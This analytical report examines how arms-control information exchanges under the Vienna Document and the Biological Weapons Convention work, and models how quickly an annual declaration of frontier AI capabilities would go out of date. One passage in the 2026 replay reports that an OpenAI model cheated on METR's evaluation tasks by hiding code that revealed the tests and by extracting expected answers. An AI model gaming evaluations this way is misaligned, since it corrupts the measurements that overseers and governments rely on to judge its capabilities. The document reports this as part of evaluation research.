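# Annual Information Exchanges Between States and the Pace of AI Change

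## How annual information exchanges between states work

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps states take to reduce mistrust of one another without limiting what any of them may possess. A government might tell its neighbours how many tanks it has and where it keeps them, warn them before a large exercise, or let their officers visit an air base. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes the standard UN definition of CBMs as planned procedures "to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries.

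An annual information exchange is a confidence-building measure (CBM) in which each state sends the others a declaration in an agreed format once a year. In one of the two best-known examples, under the Vienna Document, the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Canada and Russia, exchange data about their armed forces. In the other, under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons, states report on laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. Governments and researchers now discuss whether states could reassure one another about advanced AI by similar means. One difficulty is that AI capabilities can change a great deal between yearly declarations.

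Puscas notes that states have used confidence-building measures for centuries, but that the term entered diplomatic language during the Cold War. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which set out voluntary measures for notifying one another of major military activities and observing them. On Soviet territory, these measures applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. The Stockholm Document of 1986 extended the area to the Urals and provided for verification. The first Vienna Document introduced the annual exchange of military information in 1990.

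### What an exchange guards against

Suppose a government sees on satellite images that two brigades are forty kilometres from its border. They may be based there, or they may have come for an exercise or to invade. If the government does not know which units are normally stationed there and at what strength, it has to guess, and a cautious general staff errs towards overestimating the threat. The government calls up reserves and moves its own brigades forward. The neighbour, which had planned only an exercise, now sees a mobilisation across the border and has to make the same guess.

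The case for exchanging information requires only that some crises escalate because each side overestimates what the other has or means to do, and that a fairly easy exchange of facts would reduce the overestimate. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted, gives misperception a prominent causal role in both world wars and in later wars from Korea to Iraq. That is a stronger claim than the case needs, and a doubtful one for 1939.

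A list of units, locations and equipment helps correct misjudgments about capabilities. The government in the example can look up the two brigades and find that they have been there for years. Intentions are harder to judge, because a government that plans to attack can still file an accurate list of its tanks. Budgets and procurement plans give some idea of what a state is preparing for over the next several years, and an exercise announced six weeks in advance causes less alarm than one that appears unexplained on a satellite image.

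More information does not always calm a situation. Some workshop participants worried about overload, and Shoker and colleagues point out that states often hold back from escalating because they distrust their own intelligence about an adversary. Sensors that can track submarines at sea could make a nuclear power fear for the ones it relies on to retaliate. Shoker and colleagues still generally think that access to accurate information favours stability, but a yearly declaration may not stay accurate until the next one.

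With AI, a government might above all misjudge the state of another country's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A defence ministry knows how many tanks it has because it bought them, but it does not automatically know what a company in its own country finished training last week, and the company may be using internal models that it has not released. Shoker and colleagues conclude that many confidence-building measures for AI will have to involve people outside government, and that the companies could carry out some of them.

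### The Vienna Document

The current version of the Vienna Document dates from 2011. *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) describes it as politically binding on all 57 participating states. This means that governments have promised to follow it, but no parliament ratified it as a treaty and no court can enforce it. It applies to Europe as far as the Urals and to the Central Asian states, so it does not cover Russian forces in Siberia or American forces in the United States.

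Its reporting duties run on several different clocks:

| What a state reports | When |
|---|---|
| Calendar of the coming year's notifiable exercises | By 15 November |
| Forces, equipment and deployment plans | By 15 December, valid as of 1 January |
| Defence policy, force planning and budgets | Once a year, within three months of the approval of its military budget |
| An exercise above the threshold | At least 42 days before the start |
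| An exercise above the threshold that the troops themselves did not know was coming | When the troops begin it |
| An unusual military activity that worries another state | Within 48 hours of that state's request |

The term "annual exchange" usually refers to the December data. The OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes how officials from the participating states meet in Vienna in the middle of that month to trade information on their forces. Each state sets out its command structure down to the level of the brigade or regiment, a unit of perhaps a few thousand soldiers. For each unit, it gives the name, superior headquarters, normal peacetime location, authorised peacetime strength and numbers of major weapons, such as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, helicopters and heavy artillery.

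A unit's "authorised" strength is the number of people it is supposed to have, and its "normal" location is where it is usually based. Neither changes when a battalion leaves for a month's training. In effect, the drafters chose slow-changing facts about an army for the yearly report.

They also dated the report slightly forward. Each state declares in December its figures for 1 January, so the other states already have them when they take effect. This only works if a defence ministry can predict the figures for each of its brigades two weeks ahead, which it can do in peacetime.

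Even the chapter on annual data includes a report triggered by an event. If a state plans to enlarge an active combat unit by more than 1,500 troops for more than 21 days, it must include the plan in its December data. If the plan arises later in the year, the state must give the others 42 days' notice. A state supplies technical data on a new type of weapon once, no later than when it first deploys the weapon in the area.

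The defence-planning information extends further into the future. In it, a state explains its defence policy and doctrine, how it intends to change the size, structure and equipment of its forces over the coming years, and what it has spent and plans to spend. These reports arrive at different times of the year because each state's deadline depends on its budget. Other states can ask questions about them.

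A separate chapter covers exercises. A state must give written notice at least 42 days ahead if an exercise will involve at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. At 13,000 troops it must also invite observers. The notice covers the purpose of the exercise, its dates and area, and the forces taking part. Snap exercises, which commanders order without warning the troops involved, are exempt from the 42-day requirement because advance notice would undermine a test of readiness. The exemption is wide, since a government can avoid giving six weeks' warning by calling its exercise a snap one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that states have since agreed to four additions, which they apply without having changed the official text, and that one of these is to give notice of some major activities below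 the thresholds.

All of these notices depend on the state holding the exercise, which counts its own troops and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Under the procedure for unusual military activities, however, any state worried by unscheduled and militarily significant activity outside the troops' normal peacetime locations can ask for an explanation. The state carrying out the activity must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not settle the matter, the worried state can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours, and either state can call in all the participating states.

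The system includes some on-site checks. According to the OSCE, each state must accept up to three inspections of military sites a year, though some sensitive areas are exempt. Evaluation teams can also visit a unit to compare it with its entry in the December data.

The annual exchange is only one part of the Vienna Document and would be much weaker on its own. An analyst can interpret an exercise notice more easily with a list of the units involved and where they are normally based. The list, in turn, stays useful in July because any large departure from it should have led to a notice by then. If no notice has come, other states can assume that the January information is still roughly accurate, provided that everyone is complying.

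### Russia's refusal

That proviso failed before the annual exchange did. In 2021, as Russian forces gathered near its border, Ukraine invoked the procedure for unusual military activities. Rosa Hernández (2023) recounts in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that Russia declined to answer and denied any obligation to do so, though it accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Early in 2022, Russia stopped hosting inspections and evaluation visits, citing the pandemic.

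On 26 January 2022, Russia voluntarily briefed the other states on a joint exercise with Belarus. Its delegation said that the numbers of troops and major weapons stayed below the notification threshold. Narayan recalls this in *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*, a British statement to the OSCE in February 2026, and adds that Russia then missed every meeting that other states called under the risk-reduction provisions. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022. Narayan speaks for a government that supports Ukraine, but the Russian assurance quoted in the statement is specific.

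It is hard to blame the reporting interval for any of this, because the rules already gave Russia only 48 hours to explain itself, and a 24-hour rule would have met the same refusal. The short deadline did make the refusal visible within days, while there was still time to draw conclusions from it. Under a purely annual system, nothing would have been due until the following December.

Next, Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian arms control delegation in Vienna, announced in a letter that Russia would not supply its yearly information for 2023. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates the letter to 16 January 2023. By February, according to an official whom Hernández quotes, 50 states had delivered their information. Four more, Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine, had delivered late, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had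 sent nothing for years. Together with Russia, these make up all 57 OSCE states.

Gavrilov objected to a lack of reciprocity. The Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine had announced in November that it would stay out of the next exchange. Gavrilov argued that anything Russia gave the other participants would still reach both countries. In March 2023 a Foreign Ministry official, Nikolay Kobrinets, repeated the argument to TASS, the Russian state news agency. He added that 29 states had sent certain notifications late and that verification had become a way of gathering intelligence for Ukraine's benefit. The United States replied that it was meeting all its commitments, including those towards Russia.

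This explanation of why Russia stopped fits poorly with the order of events, since Russia had refused to answer Ukraine in 2021 and closed its bases to inspectors before the Czech suspension. But it describes fairly well how a multilateral exchange works. Once a declaration has gone to more than fifty governments, the sender cannot keep it from the government it fears most, and in wartime the location of every brigade is very useful to an enemy.

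Kobrinets also maintained that Russia was not renouncing its obligations. The German Federal Foreign Office, however, dates Russia's permanent retreat from the Vienna Document to March 2022. It says the system still works for most of the other states, with many visits and inspections, some of them bilateral, though Armenia and Azerbaijan take part only to a limited extent. Russia does not appear close to returning. In *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Yulia Zhdanova, the current head of the delegation, doubted on 6 December 2026 whether the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control mechanism.

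### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC exchange is simpler and weaker than the Vienna one. Each state party fills in a set of forms and sends them to a small support unit in Geneva, usually as PDFs. The forms cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 April, according to *How to submit*, the guidance from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The BWC data are therefore due three and a half months after the end of the period they describe, whereas the Vienna data are due two weeks before their date of validity.

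There are six forms, lettered A to G without a D, which states dropped in 2011.

- On form A, a state lists its research centres and laboratories, in particular those with the highest level of biological containment, and gives their location, funding and general line of work. A second part covers its national biodefence programme: the aims, the money, the facilities and the contractors.
- Form B is for outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern.
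- Form C deals with the publication of research results and the use of the knowledge.
- Form E is for legislation, regulations and other measures, for example on exports of dangerous pathogens or on laboratory security.
- On form F, a state declares past offensive or defensive biological programmes, going back to 1946.
- Form G lists vaccine production facilities.

A state with no changes to report can tick "nothing new to declare" against a form and give the year of its last full entry. This is honest and saves work, but a return from this April may refer the reader to a description written many years ago. Form F would hardly need yearly updates anyway for a programme that ended in 1969.

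These declarations are politically binding, like the Vienna Document. The treaty does not mention them. According to UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions*, states file them in accordance with decisions of the BWC's Review Conferences, where the parties review the treaty every few years. Nobody verifies the declarations, and critics have complained for decades that the Convention has no inspectorate. Shoker and colleagues mistakenly list the BWC among agreements with third-party verification. A reader of form A who doubts the description of a laboratory can ask questions through diplomatic channels or compare it with scientific publications and satellite images, but an inspection team will visit only if the state invites one.

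The deadline is also flexible. In its guidance, UNODA allows a state to submit at any time if it has to, because it considers a late return much better than none. Many states file nothing in a given year. The public can read a return only if the state that wrote it agrees.

The forms also contain nothing like the Vienna Document's 42-day notice. A state that opens a new high-containment laboratory in February has no duty under this exchange to tell the others until April of the following year. Disease outbreaks have a faster channel in the International Health Regulations, which require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, and Form B serves as a later record.

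### Why once a year was often enough

Armoured brigades and laboratories take years to create. To raise a new brigade, a government has to recruit and train several thousand people, build barracks, and order tanks long before the factory delivers them. If an army of twenty brigades adds one every other year, its January list will stay accurate through December in half of all years and will be one brigade short at worst. A maximum-containment laboratory needs design, construction and lengthy testing before anyone may work in it with a dangerous virus. Monthly reports would mostly have repeated the previous month's figures.

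The yearly cycle also matches how governments work. Parliaments vote on spending once a year, and the vote largely settles how many soldiers a brigade may have and which equipment it will receive. A defence ministry already compiles most of this information for its own use, and converting it into the agreed format takes a few officials some weeks. The same is true of a health or science ministry that licenses laboratories and vaccine plants.

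Declarations were also easier to check because tanks and barracks are large and stay in place, so they show up on satellite images and an inspector can count them. A false entry in the December data therefore carried some risk of exposure for as long as the unit existed, and other states could notice a big change between declarations even if nobody reported it. Laboratories are harder to judge from outside, because a building with high-containment equipment looks much the same whether the people inside are developing a vaccine or a weapon.

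The yearly cycle was never a very good fit for these subjects. It worked because states chose to report their more stable features, in a period when those features were in fact stable. The BWC forms capture buildings, budgets and programmes reasonably well, but a research team can change what it is working on in a week without changing its building. Brigades change slowly only in peacetime. By the time Russia withheld its figures for 2023, its army was losing men and equipment in Ukraine and replacing them continually, and a list valid on 1 January would probably have been badly wrong by spring.

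### Measures proposed for AI

Proposals for AI have so far borrowed more from other kinds of CBM than from the yearly declaration. An early example is the workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley lab held in 2023, which is now partly of historical interest because its participants had GPT-4 in mind. They proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, transparency reports and system cards, ways of tracing and watermarking AI-generated content, joint red teaming (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses), table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations, but not a yearly declaration.

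Shoker and colleagues set no reporting interval for the hotlines, incident reports or system cards, but each has its own natural timing. States use a hotline only in a crisis, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military declined a call from the US defence secretary. Incident sharing happens in response to events, but the participants could not settle which events should count. They suggested distinguishing the discovery of a dangerous new capability, such as an ability to design a biochemical agent, from the large-scale misuse of a model, for instance in a disinformation campaign. They also left open why a company or a state would report its own incidents, and how others could trust the report while the company protected its trade secrets and its users' privacy.

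System cards come closest to a declaration. In these documents, developers describe a model's purpose, its limits and what testers found. Developers usually publish a card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Workshop participants liked system cards because they give outsiders some idea of a model's capabilities without giving them access to the model or enough detail to copy it. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have trouble checking the contents, and that adversaries have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate a model's abilities. They therefore want joint red teaming to back up the cards.

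They mention another problem that has no real parallel in the older exchanges. After training a model, its developer does not fully know what it can do, and further testing often reveals new capabilities. A defence ministry that reports 300 tanks in December knows how many it has, even if it lies about the number. A company that describes a model it finished in November may unknowingly leave out a capability that its testers or users discover in March, so the declaration can become wrong even if the model has not changed.

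The main argument in the proceedings for using CBMs on AI is that they are flexible. They are not legally binding, can start small and grow more specific as the technology develops, and are easier to modify or drop than a treaty. This is plausible for an arrangement between two governments or a handful of companies, but too optimistic as a general claim. The Vienna Document is not legally binding either, yet its participants have not managed to update it since 2011 because changes need everyone's consent.

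In UNIDIR's 2024 study of multilateral confidence-building measures (CBMs), Puscas finds growing support for CBMs on AI but very little discussion of what they would contain or who would take part. Much of that support comes from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where states with opposed positions favour CBMs for different reasons. Some insist that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty on such weapons. Others, including Russia, consider CBMs worthwhile whether or not a treaty follows. A state that sees a CBM as a step towards a treaty will probably want reporting categories that a treaty could later limit, while a state that hopes to avoid a treaty will probably want vague ones.

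The study lists possible measures, both narrow and broad, and tested the list on a group of states in a workshop and a survey. Puscas presents the list as tentative, a way to find out what governments would be comfortable with. Governments would still have to agree on a format, and then on a deadline for filling it in.

One precedent in the study suggests that information exchanges about AI may be at an early stage. When the OSCE states agreed their first CBMs for cyber security in 2013, they acknowledged that they had no shared vocabulary and might misunderstand one another as a result. One of the measures was to voluntarily exchange lists of the terms each country used, in the hope of producing a common glossary later. Governments that want to report on frontier models would face the same task, and the meaning of "frontier" changes with each new generation of models.

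## What it means for a declaration to be out of date, and how to measure it

A declaration can be out of date because it is old, because its subject has changed since, or because the form has no place for what now matters. Each fault can occur without the others, though people tend to confuse them because an old report on a fast-changing subject often has all three. Filing more often does not fix all of them.

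A declaration can be old without being out of date. If a state declared in 1992, on Form F of the BWC declarations, that it had ended a weapons programme in 1969, that entry is still correct more than thirty years later. An archive might later reveal something the state left out, but then the entry was wrong from the start rather than out of date.

Drift, meaning how far the thing reported has changed since the reference date, can make a very recent report wrong. Experts from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. They wrote it in December 2024, and the UK government (2025) published it on 29 January. Between those dates, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*, OpenAI shared early test results for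 a new model, o3, that showed significantly stronger performance, so the survey was already behind when it was published. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the survey's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his co-authors Clare and Prunkl later announced a first update between yearly editions because one report a year could not keep up.

A reporting category can also become obsolete even when the returns are recent and accurate. In 1940 a general staff might have received a perfect count, taken that morning, of a neighbour's cavalry horses, but horses were by then a poor measure of military strength. Categories in an AI declaration could become obsolete too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A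 notice added in May 2026 to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a declaration asked for this number, one state might have a model with a true horizon of 20 hours and another a model with 100, and the declared figures would not reliably show the difference. Filing monthly instead of annually would not help, because each measurement would be just as unreliable.

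When a category becomes obsolete, states need a new declaration form, but no formula can determine when that has happened. Age and drift are easier to measure.

### Age of information

Communications engineers use the term "age of information" for the time since the newest update a recipient holds was generated. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines the age at time t as t − u, where u is the timestamp of the freshest update received so far. According to *Information Latency* (2026), which applies the idea to economics, the literature began with a 2012 paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser. The original motivation was road safety. Cars that broadcast safety messages to one another need those messages to be recent, but if every car transmits as often as it can, the messages queue up and arrive late.

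For a declaration, the timestamp is the reference date and the recipient is another government. The definition applies to delays of months as well as milliseconds. The figures for declarations below are original calculations that combine this definition with the two exchanges' deadlines and assumed growth rates.

Let T be the interval between reports, and d the reporting delay between the reference date and the moment another state receives the report. A report is already d old when it arrives. It then ages by a month every month until the next one replaces it, at which point its age is d + T. Plotted over several years, the age looks like the teeth of a saw. Each tooth rises in a straight line, so the average lies halfway up:

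average age = d + T/2

Vienna Document data arrive just before their reference date, so d is effectively zero, and their age runs from 0 to about 12 months and averages 6. The age of a BWC declaration, counted from year-end, runs from 3.5 to 15.5 months and averages 9.5. Although both exchanges are annual, BWC declarations are on average more than 50% older than Vienna Document data.

Counting from year-end understates how old the information in the BWC forms can be. News of a disease outbreak in early January can take more than fifteen months to reach other governments through these forms.

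The calculation also assumes that states file on time, which many do not. In Yates and colleagues' general formula, uneven gaps between reports raise the average age even if the number of reports stays the same. If a state files two reports in two years with gaps of 6 and 18 months instead of 12 and 12, the average age, ignoring the delay, rises from 6 months to 7.5, because a randomly timed crisis is three times as likely to fall in the long gap as in the short one. If a state files its BWC return only every other year, the age reaches 27.5 months and averages 15.5.

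The average is the right figure for a crisis that could come at any time of year. But a government that wants to hide a build-up can begin just after filing, and in that case the maximum, d + T, is the safer figure for planning.

### From age to drift

A declaration's age alone does not show whether it has misled anyone. Luo, Delfani and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* that age ignores both how the source changes and what the recipient needs the information for. Engineers have devised variants that address this. "Version age" increases only when the source produces something new, so by that measure the 1992 entry on Form F is fully up to date. The "age of incorrect information" measures how long the recipient has been wrong.

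These variants come closer to what a government cares about, but to calculate them, it would have to know what has happened in the other country since the last report. A government that knew this would have little need for the report. To calculate plain age, it needs only the reference date and the current date.

To estimate drift, the recipient has to assume something about how the subject changes. Yates and colleagues describe how error grows as information ages in systems that engineers try to track. In a stable system the error grows for a while and then levels off, while in an unstable one it grows exponentially. A brigade in peacetime is roughly stable because soldiers leave and recruits arrive but the headcount stays near the authorised strength, so a three-year-old figure may be about as good as last year's. Frontier AI has so far looked much more like the exponential case.

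If a quantity doubles every D months, its true value after a given time exceeds the declared value by this factor:

drift = 2^(age/D)

METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in a little under four and a half months since 2023, so doubling times of seven and four months are reasonable test cases for AI. Suppose a state declares that its best model has a time horizon of four hours. Twelve months later, other governments are still using that figure, but the best model has a horizon of about 13 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or 32 hours if it is four.

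| | Vienna timetable | BWC timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Age on arrival | 0 months | 3.5 months |
| Age just before the next report | 12 months | 15.5 months |
| Average age | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| Drift just before the next report, D = 7 | 3.3 times | 4.6 times |
| Drift just before the next report, D = 4 | 8 times | 14.7 times |
| Share of the year with drift above 2, D = 7 | 42% | 71% |
| Share of the year with drift above 2, D = 4 | 67% | 96% |

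On the BWC timetable with a doubling time of four months, the true value is 1.8 times the declared value when the declaration arrives and reaches twice the declared value two weeks later. This ratio is 5.2 at the average age of 9.5 months, but it averages about 6.2 over the whole cycle because it rises most in the last months.

For comparison, an army that adds one brigade to its twenty every other year grows by about 2.5% a year and would take some 28 years to double. Yearly declarations that are off by a factor of eight for AI would have an error for the army that most general staffs could tolerate.

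The drift formula assumes that states report on a fixed schedule. If they instead report when something changes, the absence of a report is also evidence about whether anything has changed, and the age of the last declaration no longer determines its error.

### The longest interval that keeps drift in bounds

Governments could also start from the error they are willing to accept and work back to a timetable. Call the largest acceptable drift k. Drift peaks just before the next report, when the age is d + T, so the condition is that 2^((d + T)/D) must not exceed k. Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for the interval gives the longest one allowed:

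T = D log₂(k) − d

If the true value must never exceed twice the declared one, then k = 2 and the formula reduces to T = D − d, because the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. With a doubling time of four months and no delay, states would have to report at least every four months. With the BWC's delay of three and a half months, they would have to report at least every two weeks. A government that could tolerate a factor of four would need reports only every four and a half months, even with that delay.

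With a doubling time of three months, a factor of two and the BWC's delay, the formula gives a negative interval, because the value has more than doubled before the report arrives. Even daily reports would be out of date if each took three and a half months to prepare. Progress could become that fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. This estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times if models from other labs are included.

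Preparing the report a month faster therefore lowers the maximum age by as much as shortening the interval by a month. It lowers the average age by twice as much, because the average includes all of d but only half of T. With a doubling time of four months, quarterly reports that took three and a half months to arrive would be wrong by a factor of about three at worst. If the delay were two weeks, they would stay within a factor of two.

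Some delay is hard to avoid. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, because runs fail and people have to check whether the model cheated. Outside review takes longer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. A foreign government that waited for the review would have relied on information nearly four months old, slightly older than a BWC return on the day it is due. But it would also have learned that METR agreed the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, while thinking it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

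Shortening the interval can lengthen the delay. Yates and colleagues describe a simple queue in which updates arrive at random and a single server processes them in order, taking a random amount of time over each. Average age is lowest when the server is busy about 53% of the time. If updates arrive much faster than this, they wait behind older ones and are stale when they get through. A ministry that has to check every declaration for secrets could have the same problem, though unlike the server, it could discard a superseded draft and start on the newest.

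### What the formulas leave out

No single number can describe an AI model's capability. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A declaration could be wrong by a factor of eight about programming and still be nearly right about some other skill. A single value of D for "AI" would hide these differences, so a serious calculation would need a separate D for each item reported.

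The measurements are also rough compared with the drift they are supposed to reveal. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, so anyone enforcing a limit of k = 2 on single measurements would often be unable to tell whether a declaration had breached it. Revisions to the test can also make a declaration look out of date when the model has not changed. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

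Growth is also uneven. The doubling curve is smooth, but the frontier moves only when developers finish a new model. A declaration filed the day before a major new model is out of date almost at once, while one filed the day after may stay accurate for months. The formula gives a fair idea of the drift to expect over several years of reports but is a poor guide to whether last month's report still holds.

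A doubled score also does not necessarily double the danger. A model that can do eight-hour programming tasks instead of four-hour ones may be no more useful to someone planning an attack, while a small improvement elsewhere might let it complete the one step that earlier models could not. Choosing the tolerance k is therefore a political judgment about which errors would change a government's decisions, and a factor of two has no advantage except easy arithmetic.

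The direction of the error matters too. Luo and colleagues describe measures that treat a missed alarm as more urgent than a false one, which makes sense for a machine that might overheat. That priority is less clearly right between governments, because a false alarm can itself set off a mobilisation. Since AI capabilities have mostly grown, an old declaration will usually understate them, and a reader who takes it at face value will miss recent advances. But defence ministries know how old a declaration is and will add their own guess about what has changed since. Cautious staff will guess high, which brings back the overestimate that the exchange was meant to prevent.

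## How much of an annual AI declaration would go out of date

Doubling times of four or seven months describe a trend over several years. Examining a single year shows which entries in a declaration would go out of date, and when. Suppose the United States had sent other governments a declaration about its companies' frontier models, accurate as of 1 January 2026, and a foreign ministry consulted it in early December. No such declaration exists, but published test results are enough to fill in a few of its entries and check them eleven months later.

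### Replaying 2026

One entry might have covered paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025 and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest public model, reports 41.3% for that model. A ministry that relied on the old figure would have underestimated this rate by a factor of more than 16.

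This factor makes the change look larger than some other measures would, because a percentage that starts near zero can multiply many times. The share of projects that the best agent failed fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a drop of two fifths. But on either measure, the earlier figure would have badly misled a labour ministry estimating how much freelance work AI could take over.

The error also grew in jumps. Three other models in Anthropic's table, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, so the entry was wrong by a factor of about eight until 9 November, when Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the error. Some other skills changed much less with the same release. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, up from 83.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but 64.9% on controlling simulated robots, up from 27.6%.

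The declaration could not have contained an entry for ARC-AGI-3, because the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test only in March. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that people could solve all the games while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In a companion piece, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports a score of 79% for Fable 5.2. Between two yearly declarations, researchers found a large gap between people and machines, and AI companies closed most of it.

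With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for an earlier model. The choice of set-up made a difference of about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, so a declared score would mean little without a description of how the testers got it.

A defence ministry would probably have turned first to the entry on hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of a leap in this ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released Claude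 Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that the company judged sufficient for general use. A declaration that correctly described every American model's hacking ability in January could therefore have lacked the most important fact about the subject by the end of April.

A time horizon declared in January would have been out of date by February. The declaration would have given about six hours, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. If the horizon had doubled every four months from six hours in January, it would have reached about 40 hours by December, but METR's existing tasks could not have confirmed this because they are unreliable above 16 hours.

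Cheating made the measurement harder still. In June METR (2026) ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected these more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. A state updating its declared time horizon in the middle of the year would have had trouble producing any number.

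METR published new measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

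### How solid the doubling time is

A government could probably rely more on the doubling time in METR's chart than on the time horizons themselves. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded at each task and treated the result as exact. In the autumn of 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

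Changing a four-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives a range of 3.6 to 4.4 months, so the horizon would grow by a factor of about 6.6 to 10 in a year instead of exactly 8. A ministry would therefore know fairly well how fast a declared horizon was going out of date, even if it doubted the horizon itself.

Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The paper estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Among tasks that take a person about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

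Part of the rapid growth up to 2024 may thus reflect models passing through a range where longer tasks were not much harder. This matters less for 2026, because the frontier had already moved past that range to tasks where difficulty does rise with length. For these tasks, Bengio and colleagues cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Tripling in seven months implies a doubling time of about four and a half months, close to METR's figure.

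### Whether progress is speeding up

METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

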